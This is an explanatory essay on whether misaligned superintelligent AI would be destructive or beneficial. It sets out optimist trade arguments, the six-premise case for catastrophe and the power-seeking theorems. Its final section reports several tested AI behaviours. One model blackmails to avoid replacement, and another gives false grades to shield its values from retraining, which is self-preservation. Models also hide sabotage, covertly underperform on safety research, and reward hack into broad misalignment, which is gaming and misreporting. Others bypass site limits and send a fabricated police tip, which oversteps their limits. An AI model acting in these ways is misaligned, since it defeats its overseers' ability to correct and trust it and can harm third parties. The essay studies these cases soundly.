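# Would misaligned advanced AI be destructive or beneficial?

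## What does the optimistic view claim?

AI researchers, philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about what a very capable AI with the wrong goals would do. Many expect it to kill people or take everything they own. Others expect it to trade with people, and a few of those think the result could be better than today's world.

A misaligned AI, sometimes called "unaligned", pursues goals its makers or users do not want. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes economic, scientific and military ability in that description. Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, so both sides argue from models, history and the behaviour of weaker systems.

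MIRI says an AI has a goal if it keeps steering the world toward a particular long-term outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Stockfish, a chess program, has a goal in this sense because it plays to win, changes its plan when the opponent blocks it, and doesn't let up to be fair.

Optimists in this dispute accept that an AI may end up with the wrong goals but deny that disaster would follow. Some people are optimistic for a different reason: they think companies will manage to give AIs roughly the right goals, so the problem will never come up. Several writers hold both opinions, which causes confusion, because good behaviour by today's chatbots supports the hope that companies will succeed but does little to show that an AI with the wrong goals would be safe.

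### Doing what people ask, and wanting what they want

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, once called an AI aligned with its operator when it tries to do what the operator wants. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who co-founded the labour-automation company Mechanize, noted that this covers two different cases. An AI might do what the operator wants because they have a deal that benefits both, or because it has the operator's own values and would pursue the same things without a deal.

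Barnett's example uses the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it famous, imagined it turning first the Earth and then growing portions of the universe into paperclips. Barnett instead imagines somebody hiring it. The maximiser does the work properly because it needs the wage, which it spends on paperclips. The employer gets the work done and the maximiser gets more paperclips, although neither cares about the other's goals.

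This distinction affects how hard alignment looks. If an AI must share human values, and small errors in those values lead to huge losses when a very capable system acts on them, its makers have to get the values almost exactly right. If it only has to keep its bargains, they need much less from the AI but depend more on laws, a market, and enough other parties with an interest in maintaining both. It seems to Barnett that people often disagree about the difficulty of alignment because they disagree about whether AIs must share human values or only keep their bargains.

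Critics objected to Barnett's use of "aligned". They said a maximiser that works for wages is a misaligned AI that finds cooperation useful for the moment, and that calling it aligned obscures this condition. By the usual definition, the hired maximiser is misaligned. Barnett replied that the same standard makes people misaligned with one another nearly all the time, yet they trade peacefully, as a diner and a restaurant cook do. One critic answered that most people care a little about strangers and few want them to suffer, while future AIs may well differ from us more than we differ from one another. Another pointed to farm animals, which live among far stronger beings with different needs and do badly. Barnett replied that people share no legal system with animals and cannot make contracts with them. The restaurant example shows that trade can work without shared values, but it is much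 weaker evidence about trade between parties of very unequal strength, which is the case that matters with a superintelligence.

### Four claims that can come apart

Optimists seldom make a single claim. Most of them make some mixture of these:

Optimists claim that AIs would be better than people at coordination, meaning they would be better at reaching and keeping arrangements that leave each party better off than if it had acted separately.

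The peace claim: AIs would deal with people through trade and law, even once they were strong enough to win a fight.

The productivity claim: an economy in which AIs do most of the work would produce far more than today's does.

The value claim: the world that came out of all this would be a good one.

AIs that coordinate well would not necessarily be peaceful, because they could agree to rob everyone else. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi treats very good coordination as a danger for this reason. He thinks owners respect each other's property because each fears being next if theft becomes normal. AIs that could act as a single body would have no such fear and no use for property rules. His case for peace therefore needs AIs that coordinate well enough to keep a property system running, but not well enough to gang up on others. An experiment that found AIs coordinating superbly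 would support the claim that they coordinate well, but weaken Assadi's argument that they would be peaceful.

The productivity claim is also separate. It could be true even if an AI had killed everyone, because the AI could still build factories at tremendous speed. The size of the output doesn't determine who receives it. In Assadi's picture, people may do no useful work and live off the land, shares and companies they own. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect AIs to keep buying human labour for much longer than many commentators think. If people lost both their property and their jobs, both pictures would be wrong even if output kept rising.

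### Good for whom?

Even if the AIs coordinate, keep the peace and make the world enormously rich, whether that is good depends on who it should be good for. Writers on the subject give at least three different answers.

The main benefits for people now alive would be better medicine and higher incomes. Barnett argues that faster AI development would bring medical advances that could save billions of lives, so delay would mean more deaths. But he has written that he does not think he would accept a cure for ageing if it meant raising the chance of human extinction by something like 40 percentage points.

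Someone who cares about the long-term future of the human species will weigh outcomes differently from someone who cares about the people alive today. Delaying advanced AI by fifty years would do the species very little harm, but most adults alive today would lose their chance of seeing the benefits. Conversely, today's people could live long, rich lives while their descendants dwindled to a small minority with no influence.

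The answer changes again if all beings count equally, because those beings may include the AIs. If the AIs are conscious, their lives count toward the total, and a future with few people might be judged good. Barnett, who thinks misaligned AIs could matter morally about as much as humans do, is somewhat sympathetic to this view.

Most of the public dispute about AI risk is over what will happen, rather than whether misaligned AI would be beneficial. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It collected 209 conclusions about existential risk (extinction or something comparably bad), 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic, along with the premises behind each. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist on the optimistic side, and Roman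 Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

That is some reason to think the predictions about coordination, peace and productivity matter more to the dispute than the value claim does. But the guests of one podcast are a narrow sample. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left their value judgements unstated about 42% of the time, more often than any other kind of premise. Two people may agree that extinction would be terrible without noticing that one is thinking of the deaths of people alive now and the other of the end of the species.

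### Death, dispossession and loss of control

"Destructive" could also mean several things. AIs might kill everyone. They might leave people alive but take their property without payment, by force or by changing the rules. Or people might keep their lives and even their money but permanently lose their say over how the world runs. An argument against one of these outcomes often doesn't rule out the others.

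*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) is the clearest example of the optimistic view. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and asks when it would still refrain from taking everything. In his model, it buys what it needs at the market price as long as governments can credibly punish theft. If governments cannot do this but people can move to a rival AI's territory, a patient AI takes part of what they produce and leaves enough that they stay. If people have nowhere to go, it taxes them as a "rational autocrat" would, because impoverished people would produce less the next year. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where he says a patient owner would provide healthcare and education if these raised output.

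Thompson counts these results as catastrophe avoided, which is fair if catastrophe means extinction. But skimming and taxing without consent are expropriation, and people under the autocrat have no say in anything. If the model is right, which depends on its assumed ranking of the payoffs, it is evidence against mass killing, but it predicts expropriation and disempowerment over much of its range.

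Assadi argues that AIs would not kill people or seize their property, but he does not claim that people will stay in charge. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, he said he expects AIs to control most property in the future, more or less regardless of what anyone does, because they will earn higher wages than people and invest their earnings. People's property rights could be secure in that world while their share of wealth, and any influence that comes with it, shrank toward zero.

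In a 2023 scenario, Barnett described how humans could lose control to AI without any fighting. AIs and robots go from producing a tenth of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. People retire, keeping their titles but handing over the real decisions. The AIs are content to work for them at first, but their values drift, and eventually they stop obeying. This remains his best guess at how things could go wrong. His objection, however, is to AIs taking power by force. If people willingly transfer power through legal and economic processes, he thinks the result would probably be good, or at least morally neutral. He offers little reassurance to readers who value human control for its own sake.

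"Takeover" usually means that AIs gain control of the world's institutions and resources against human wishes, but people also use it for the peaceful handover that Barnett would welcome.

### Who holds which view

MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, hold the most pessimistic view, which they set out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) summarizes the book's claim that, by default, people will lose control of superhuman AI if it is built, and the AIs will then kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their own goals. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon. A reviewer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, thought the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned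 AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists.

Bostrom set out much of the case for expecting catastrophe earlier, in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called existential catastrophe a plausible default outcome. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith argues more cautiously. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks the worry into six premises, so readers can see which one to doubt. He later noted, in *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Without that assumption, an AI deciding whether to try faces a much more complicated choice, and most optimists start their argument from this point.

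The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), an essay that Assadi cites. He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree has few skills to sell, and mostly needs the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect his property.

Barnett, the most active of the optimists, has a financial stake in the outcome. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AIs, with the aim of "the full automation of the economy". They put the market at around $60 trillion a year, roughly what the world's workers earn. Assadi is the company's chief of staff. These interests do not make their arguments wrong. Barnett and his co-founders also dispute the premise of misalignment. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu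 (2025) reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that the bad behaviour of current models looks human rather than alien.

The other optimists concede far more. Thompson thinks a superintelligence is likely to be misaligned. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think the same of the systems they discuss, which are at least as capable as people but need not be superintelligent. They expect violence under present law because an AI's owner may switch it off or reprogram it at will, so each side does best by disabling or destroying the other first. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides have more to gain from years of trade than from defeating the other, though they say this would not solve every problem. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a similar proposal, which would also give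 an AI ownership of its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Assadi estimates the chance of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not.

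## Why would a misaligned superintelligence be destructive?

The classic argument for disaster holds that an AI could be destructive without hating anyone. *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, begins with a robot that only plays chess. Unless its designers took special care, Omohundro wrote, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, all for the sake of chess. Bostrom developed the idea into a general account of how goals relate to intelligence, Carlsmith worked out how it might apply to systems that companies have reason to build, and Yudkowsky and Soares drew the bleakest conclusion from it in their 2025 book.

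Together, their case for expecting the worst comes down to six premises:

1. Intelligence does not fix goals. A system can be extremely capable and want almost anything.
2. Training gives developers no precise control over goals, so the AI probably won't have the ones they intended.
3. For most goals, it helps to gain resources and remove threats.
4. The AI's goals have no natural stopping point. It could always do better with more.
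5. The AI is strong enough to take what it wants at little risk to itself.
6. The AI loses nothing it values if people are gone.

If all six hold, the AI takes control, and people die or lose everything in the process. MIRI describes several ways this could happen. An AI could divert the air, water, food and sunlight that people live on to other uses. It could also get rid of people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence with different goals. Even an AI that saw no threat in people might build self-copying machines so fast that their waste heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) stresses that none of this takes malice, and quotes Stephen Hawking's comparison with a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill.

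The conclusion depends on every premise. If intelligence did fix goals, so that a clever enough AI always came to care about people, the danger would come from AIs that are powerful but not yet wise, and it would shrink as they improved. If training did give precise control, the AI would want what its makers chose, and we would have to worry about the makers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, think that an AI that faithfully served a few people could let them subjugate everyone else.

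If power did not help with most goals, a misaligned AI might still do serious damage, but only locally. Carlsmith imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, supplies one town and leaves another without power. It doesn't hack into other computers or stop the engineers from correcting it. An AI whose goals had a stopping point would take what it needed to reach them and then stop. An AI that couldn't take over easily might still want to, but it would have reason to wait or strike a deal. An AI that found people useful, or cared about them slightly, might take control but keep them alive.

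The argument works only if all six premises are true. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it, would give all six together about a 26% chance. To reach MIRI's figure of more than 90% by this route alone, the average would have to be over 98% per premise. MIRI's researchers would answer that many different routes lead to the same outcome. Carlsmith assigned probabilities to his own six premises, which partly differ from these and begin with whether it will be feasible to build such systems by 2070. He estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by that date, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

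### Would a superintelligence work out what is right?

The first premise is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that, with a few exceptions, an agent of any level of intelligence could have any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals.

Many people find it hard to believe that a superintelligence could have immoral goals, because intelligence and moral sense seem to go together in humans. *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), by the philosopher Leonard Dung, argues that it could, but takes this intuition seriously. It cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

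The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that a superintelligence better than us at every kind of thinking could also ask, as people can, whether its goals make sense. It should then notice that making nothing but paperclips is not worthwhile. The philosopher Peter Railton suspects that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice everything else depend on each other. If he is right, it would be hard to remove a highly intelligent system's moral abilities without damaging its other abilities.

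Dung answers that these points concern abilities, while the thesis concerns motives. A superintelligence might give the best available answer to any moral question while caring only about paperclips. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would judge any new goal by how many paperclips would result, and changing its goal would mean fewer.

Humans do revise their deepest goals, however, which suggests that an AI might too. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That works only if the things people say they live for, like a faith or a child, are not final goals, which is a strong assumption. His better reply is that AI training may set a system's goals through a process unrelated to its reasoning, and that humans may differ in this respect.

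The mathematician Olle Häggström identified a more technical argument that a superintelligence would be moral. It assumes moral realism (there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks), that we can know these facts, and moral internalism (anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it). On these assumptions, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, 65% of the philosophers who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

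Even granting all three assumptions, Dung thinks the argument fails, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who gives sound advice but feels no pull to follow it. Internalists can accept that such a person could exist, but they say that when he tells you killing is wrong, he is only using the words and not sincerely making a moral judgement. By the same reasoning, an AI could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would add that it had never really judged killing to be wrong, which Dung notes is not comforting.

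So a superintelligence could know every moral truth without acting on any of them. Still, the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Dung himself leaves open whether developers could train an AI to handle a wide range of real tasks with an arbitrary reward. If they could not, an AI's capabilities would put some limit on its goals.

### Where the goals come from

Developers don't write a modern AI's goals. They choose a procedure that rewards good behaviour and repeatedly adjusts the system's internal numbers, and MIRI describes the result as "grown" rather than designed. Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. Carlsmith recalls a boat-racing AI that was rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks each time. Even if developers reward exactly the right thing, the AI may still learn a different goal. Carlsmith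 imagines training a system to find the way out of mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. The system may learn to look for green arrows instead, and nobody could tell until it entered a maze with the arrow in another place and went to the arrow.

Something like this happened when researchers David Ackley and Michael Littman let simulated creatures evolve in a world where trees hid them from predators. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. MIRI makes the same point about people, whose taste for sugar and fat once led them to good food and now leads them to junk food.

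In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but doubts that they would be big enough to cause disaster. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned in the strict sense but harmless. A disaster would require an AI that badly undervalues human control, or that values something else so much that nothing outweighs it. Thorstad argues that the known examples mostly involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone alive tumours to speed up the trials. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

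That is weak evidence because, as Dung points out, a model can know that the answer is no without being motivated by it. A conversation about a hypothetical mostly tests what the model knows. How current models behave when they have something to gain is better evidence, but none of them has had a real chance to take over. MIRI compares testing them to trying to find out whether somebody would abuse power in office by giving them power in a board game while they know you're watching.

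### The counting argument

If goals can be almost anything and training doesn't control them precisely, an AI could end up with the wrong ones. Pessimists often argue that this would probably be disastrous, because an AI could have an enormous number of possible goals and few of them include human welfare. MIRI compares this to a lottery in which most tickets lose. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, says their book makes a similar argument, that a much more powerful AI could turn out in a huge number of ways nobody can predict, and people wouldn't survive the vast majority of them.

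Counting possible goals gives a probability only if the goals are about equally likely, and training does not choose goals at random. Almost none of the possible settings of a neural network's weights produce good chess, yet training routinely finds ones that do.

Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He would help her, but if you shuffled his preferences between the two at random, half of the shuffles would have him rob her. With blackmail and murder added to the options, only a quarter of the shuffles would leave helping as his first choice. With a hundred crimes on the list, fewer than one in a hundred would. But a longer list doesn't make him more dangerous, because its length had no effect on how he got his values.

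A better version of the pessimists' argument starts with the fact that training checks behaviour, such as how well a system plays chess. Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. The argument should therefore count only the goals that would have earned the same rewards in training, as looking for the exit and looking for the arrow both would. These are far fewer than all possible goals, and many of them probably resemble what the trainers wanted. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce each of them, or how many would be fatal if a superintelligence had them.

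The reply to Yudkowsky and Soares offers some reason for hope, because models trained to follow instructions only when answering questions in English also followed them in programming and in other languages. The reply also argues that birth control, a favourite example of the pessimists, does not show that humans have strayed far from what evolution selected for, because most people still want children.

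One commenter answered that ignorance doesn't justify splitting the odds evenly. Someone asked for the last digit of 139! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 139) might give each digit a one-in-ten chance, until they noticed that 10 is one of those numbers, so the last digit must be 0. On this view, there is a pressure toward disaster however many goals an AI could have, because the persistence that makes it good at long tasks also makes it resist correction. The lottery comparison doesn't show that this pressure exists, which depends on whether most goals give an AI reason to seek power.

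### Why would it want power?

Bostrom called this third premise instrumental convergence. Whatever an agent's final goal is, it will probably also want to survive, keep its present goals, think better, have better technology and control more resources, as means to that end. In MIRI's example, an AI that wants to move a ball up a hill treats people in its way as it would treat a wall. It also has reason to stop them from changing its goal, since an AI with a different goal might leave the ball at the bottom.

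Simple AI systems already learn to take control of useful resources. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek among movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the teams only for hiding or seeking well, but both learned to take control of the blocks and ramps.

Humans want all sorts of things without wanting to rule the world, and people often raise this as an objection to the claim that AIs with many different goals would seek power. Carlsmith replies that most humans lack an easy opportunity. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. He treats the claim about AIs as an empirical one that could be false, since training might produce a capable planner that never considers seizing power, even where it would help. To him this looks like "a delicate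 dance", because the AI would have to understand what power could do for it and consistently ignore this.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the idea on a mathematical footing, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. Thorstad sets out a simplified version of their model. An agent moves among a finite number of states, and each state gives a fixed reward. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. For a given set of rewards R, the best plan starting from state s has total value V*(s). Turner and colleagues define the power of a state by averaging this value over all the rewards the agent might turn out to have, leaving out the reward for the state it is already in:

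Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

The factor in front keeps the number from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In this sense, an agent has a lot of power if it can do well by many different standards.

Suppose the routes open from one state include a copy of the routes open from another, once you relabel the states. Turner and colleagues proved that, for any beliefs about the states' rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling those beliefs among the states give the state with more routes greater power as give it less. They also proved that if two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, then at least as many shuffles make entering the larger region more likely to be the best move as make entering the smaller one more likely.

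In this model, shutdown is a state the agent can never leave. Suppose a very patient agent could also settle in any of nine other states, and ten different rewards are assigned to the ten states at random. Shutdown has a one in ten chance of getting the highest reward, so in the other nine cases out of ten the agent's best plan is to stay on.

This result holds for optimal plans under shuffled rewards. But the model does not cover how an AI acquires its rewards, and a result about shutdown falls far short of showing that an AI would seek conquest. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad adds that power in their sense is compatible with any goal, and an AI that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

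His neatest objection replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of connected states that the agent can enter but never leave, all of them harmless, like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that going there tends to be the best plan. So perhaps we could make a dangerous AI safe by teaching it about Dreamland, or perhaps a sensible agent would treat all the ways of counting sheep as a single option because they are so similar. The second is more believable, but it undermines the worry about shutdown, which also came from counting states. A defender could say that the real world's states, unlike Dreamland's, differ in ways that matter for many goals. That seems right, but it is an extra fact about goals and the world that doesn't follow from the theorem.

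In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines Sia, a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires, and asks what she would probably choose. He distinguishes what would be valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take too much time and might fail. He finds that random desires do bias Sia toward leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later, but he finds no general bias toward survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He thinks the biases he does find give at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome.

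In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that an agent can be perfectly good at choosing means to its goals without trying to preserve those goals. If they are right, MIRI has less reason to expect an AI to resist retraining.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that Gallow mostly studies single decisions, while the dangerous cases involve long sequences of them, where his own result about keeping choices open fits with instrumental convergence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin doubts that extreme amounts of power serve most goals better than moderate amounts. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AI able to do many things at once could pursue its goal directly while also gathering power. They think a sufficiently superior AI would lose little by taking over, which assumes premise 5.

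Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the most careful defence of the claim that AI agents would tend to seek power. He proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to prefer a position that offers everything another position offers and more. But few real choices are between two such positions, and he also proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one such an agent will choose.

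His proof compares two kinds of influence. For example, with ten possible outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any one of them and gets one of the other nine at random. An agent in the second position can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, where it is sure to be satisfied, to the second, where its chance is 11 in 12. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes prefers the second position, which gives it a chance of 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 9. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals.

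This difficulty disappears for agents close to total control. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty would do well whatever it wanted, so nearly every goal favours that position. Tarsney concludes that convergence is much more informative about an AI with a good chance of near-total control than about one among many strong rivals. He doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals, and he leaves open when gaining power means taking it from somebody else. Premise 3 therefore relies on premise 5. The case for expecting an AI to seize power is good if near-total control is within reach and the AI cares little about the people it would harm, but weak otherwise.

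### Goals with no end

The paperclip maximiser always has a use for more steel, so the fourth premise holds for it by design. Gallow gives the opposite example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the delivery.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the milk AI has a 99% chance of succeeding if it goes to the shop, and control of the world would raise that to 99.99%, but a failed takeover would get no milk. Even ignoring the delay, a takeover makes sense only if its chance of success is above 99%. Suppose the paperclip maximiser could make a million tonnes of paperclips by honest work and a thousand times as many if it ruled the world. If it values every tonne equally and a failed takeover would leave it with none, a takeover makes sense whenever its chance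 of success is above one in a thousand.

A finite target doesn't by itself make an AI safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI that only has to make at least a million paperclips. It could never be completely sure that it had succeeded, so it might keep making more to remove any remaining doubt. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, describes an AI that only wants to keep a single button pressed. Pressing a button takes little effort, but if it has to stay pressed indefinitely, there is always a chance that someone will release it. To be safe, a limited goal probably also needs a deadline, or an AI that accepts "good enough". Even the milk AI might take over, given the numbers above, if victory were quick and practically certain.

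Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect a real superintelligence to have open-ended goals like the maximiser's, because developers have strong incentives to build AIs with such goals. Their example of an open-ended goal is "maximize pleasure", which has no limit in space or time, unlike "have fun tonight". They also consider the possibility that an advanced AI might have no overall goal, only habits that different situations trigger. They reply that a very capable AI would have to be able to plan, and so could recognise that power is useful.

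An AI that recognises the value of power wouldn't necessarily want an unlimited amount of it. How much it wants may depend on whether its task has an end. Companies sell both tasks that can be finished, such as filing a tax return, and open-ended ones, such as increasing a firm's profits.

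## What kind of misalignment do today's models show?

The classic argument that misaligned AI would be disastrous is about an AI that steadily pursues one wrong goal and plans far ahead to reach it. Nobody has such a system to study, but AI companies have published a good deal about how their current models misbehave. A little of this misbehavior looks like an early version of an agent with long-term aims of its own. Much more of it comes from models that won't give up on a task, that have moral doubts about their work and keep quiet about them, or that make a different mistake each time.

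### Blackmail and bad examples

In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how Claude Opus 4 would react to emails hinting that a newer model might soon replace it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, in 84% of runs Opus 4 threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible, even when Anthropic told it that the new model would have similar values. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from other companies also took harmful actions in Anthropic's 2025 scenarios, which covered corporate espionage and murder as well as blackmail.

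Bostrom expected AIs to protect themselves as a means to their goals. But an AI that wanted some result in the outside world would have little reason to resist being replaced by a successor that wanted the same result. Opus 4 seems either to have valued its own survival or to have imitated a familiar story. Anthropic now traces the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic says its newer models no longer behave this way. If that explanation is right, a much stronger model might imitate the same stories and do great damage, but developers could make this less likely by training it on better stories. The newer models' good results are weaker evidence about situations that nobody has thought to test.

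Models can also pick up bad habits from their training tasks. For a November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic researchers gave a model some knowledge of how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks used to develop Claude. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious people and sabotage safety tools. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* stresses that nobody had trained it to do any of this. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training in one kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in general. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent.

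When the researchers presented cheating as acceptable during training, the model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour almost disappeared. Apparently the model had been learning what sort of character it was, and a character that cheats against the rules does other bad things too. This makes a badly designed reward more dangerous than the boat race suggested, since the boat only drove in circles. The same mistake in training a much stronger system could affect everything it does, though in this case the remedy was easy once somebody had spotted the problem.

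### Moral objections

Lynch and colleagues placed models from six companies in fictional workplaces and searched for situations in which they behaved badly. In one, an AI company's research agent has objected to an experiment because it would remove a model's ability to say that it withdraws consent, and the project's leader has overruled the agent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11 of them. Only one of the eleven other models ever hid its interference, in one of 20 runs, but all eleven sometimes interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs.

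In another of their tests, models tried to protect their values from retraining, which is closer to what Bostrom and MIRI predict. AI companies now use models to grade the conduct of other models. Lynch and colleagues gave grader models 18 transcripts in which a Claude model refuses an order on moral grounds, such as an order to help with mass surveillance, and asked whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions. The correct answer was always no.

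When the researchers said that a "no" would help to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 falsely answered "yes" 74% of the time. When they said that a "yes" would do so, it falsely answered "yes" only 3% of the time. When it was allowed to decline to answer, it usually did, but it still answered falsely 17% of the time.

Models will already mislead their developers to influence what later models value. The researchers chose cases that bear on Claude models' values, and models from other companies gave far fewer false answers. Many people share the values at stake and would also refuse to help with mass surveillance. But a much stronger system with this tendency would also protect values that were slightly wrong, and its developers would find those errors harder to notice and correct.

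OpenAI found something similar outside invented scenarios. On 4 November 2026 it published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, about its model GPT-6 Astra. Staff had noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To measure this, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content but different names, comments and documentation, so that one looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable.

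IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese technology news report, says Astra completed 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the other version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about the same on both. Excluding runs in which Astra openly refused, or decided in its written reasoning to withhold help, narrowed the gap from 6 percentage points to 4.7. Excluding every run with even a brief ethical doubt narrowed it to 0.75.

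Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* collects reactions from researchers, who disagreed about how alarming this was. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, thought that safety research resembles the things models learn to refuse, but not closely enough for them to refuse openly. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon described a model uncomfortable with jobs like teaching other models to break their rules. Neel Nanda answered that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Soares called the finding an "emergent surprise" and said it showed that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems.

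Excessive caution explains the gap better than an intent to undermine safety research does. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half, and OpenAI found no sign in the model's reasoning that it was hiding its abilities or trying to influence decisions about its release. However, the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning (training by reward), and OpenAI could not establish why. This illustrates Soares's point that developers don't choose a model's goals precisely, although the result was an overcautious model and not a maximiser.

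### Finishing the task at any cost

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had run commands on outside servers by exploiting flaws in their software, submitted forms it shouldn't have, and reached public data that normally costs money. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes the company as saying these cases had "minimal real-world impact". According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of them as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given.

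In one of the worst cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model did not appear to be trying to deceive anyone, and Anthropic thinks it was producing sample content. The police marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic took two months to discover what had happened.

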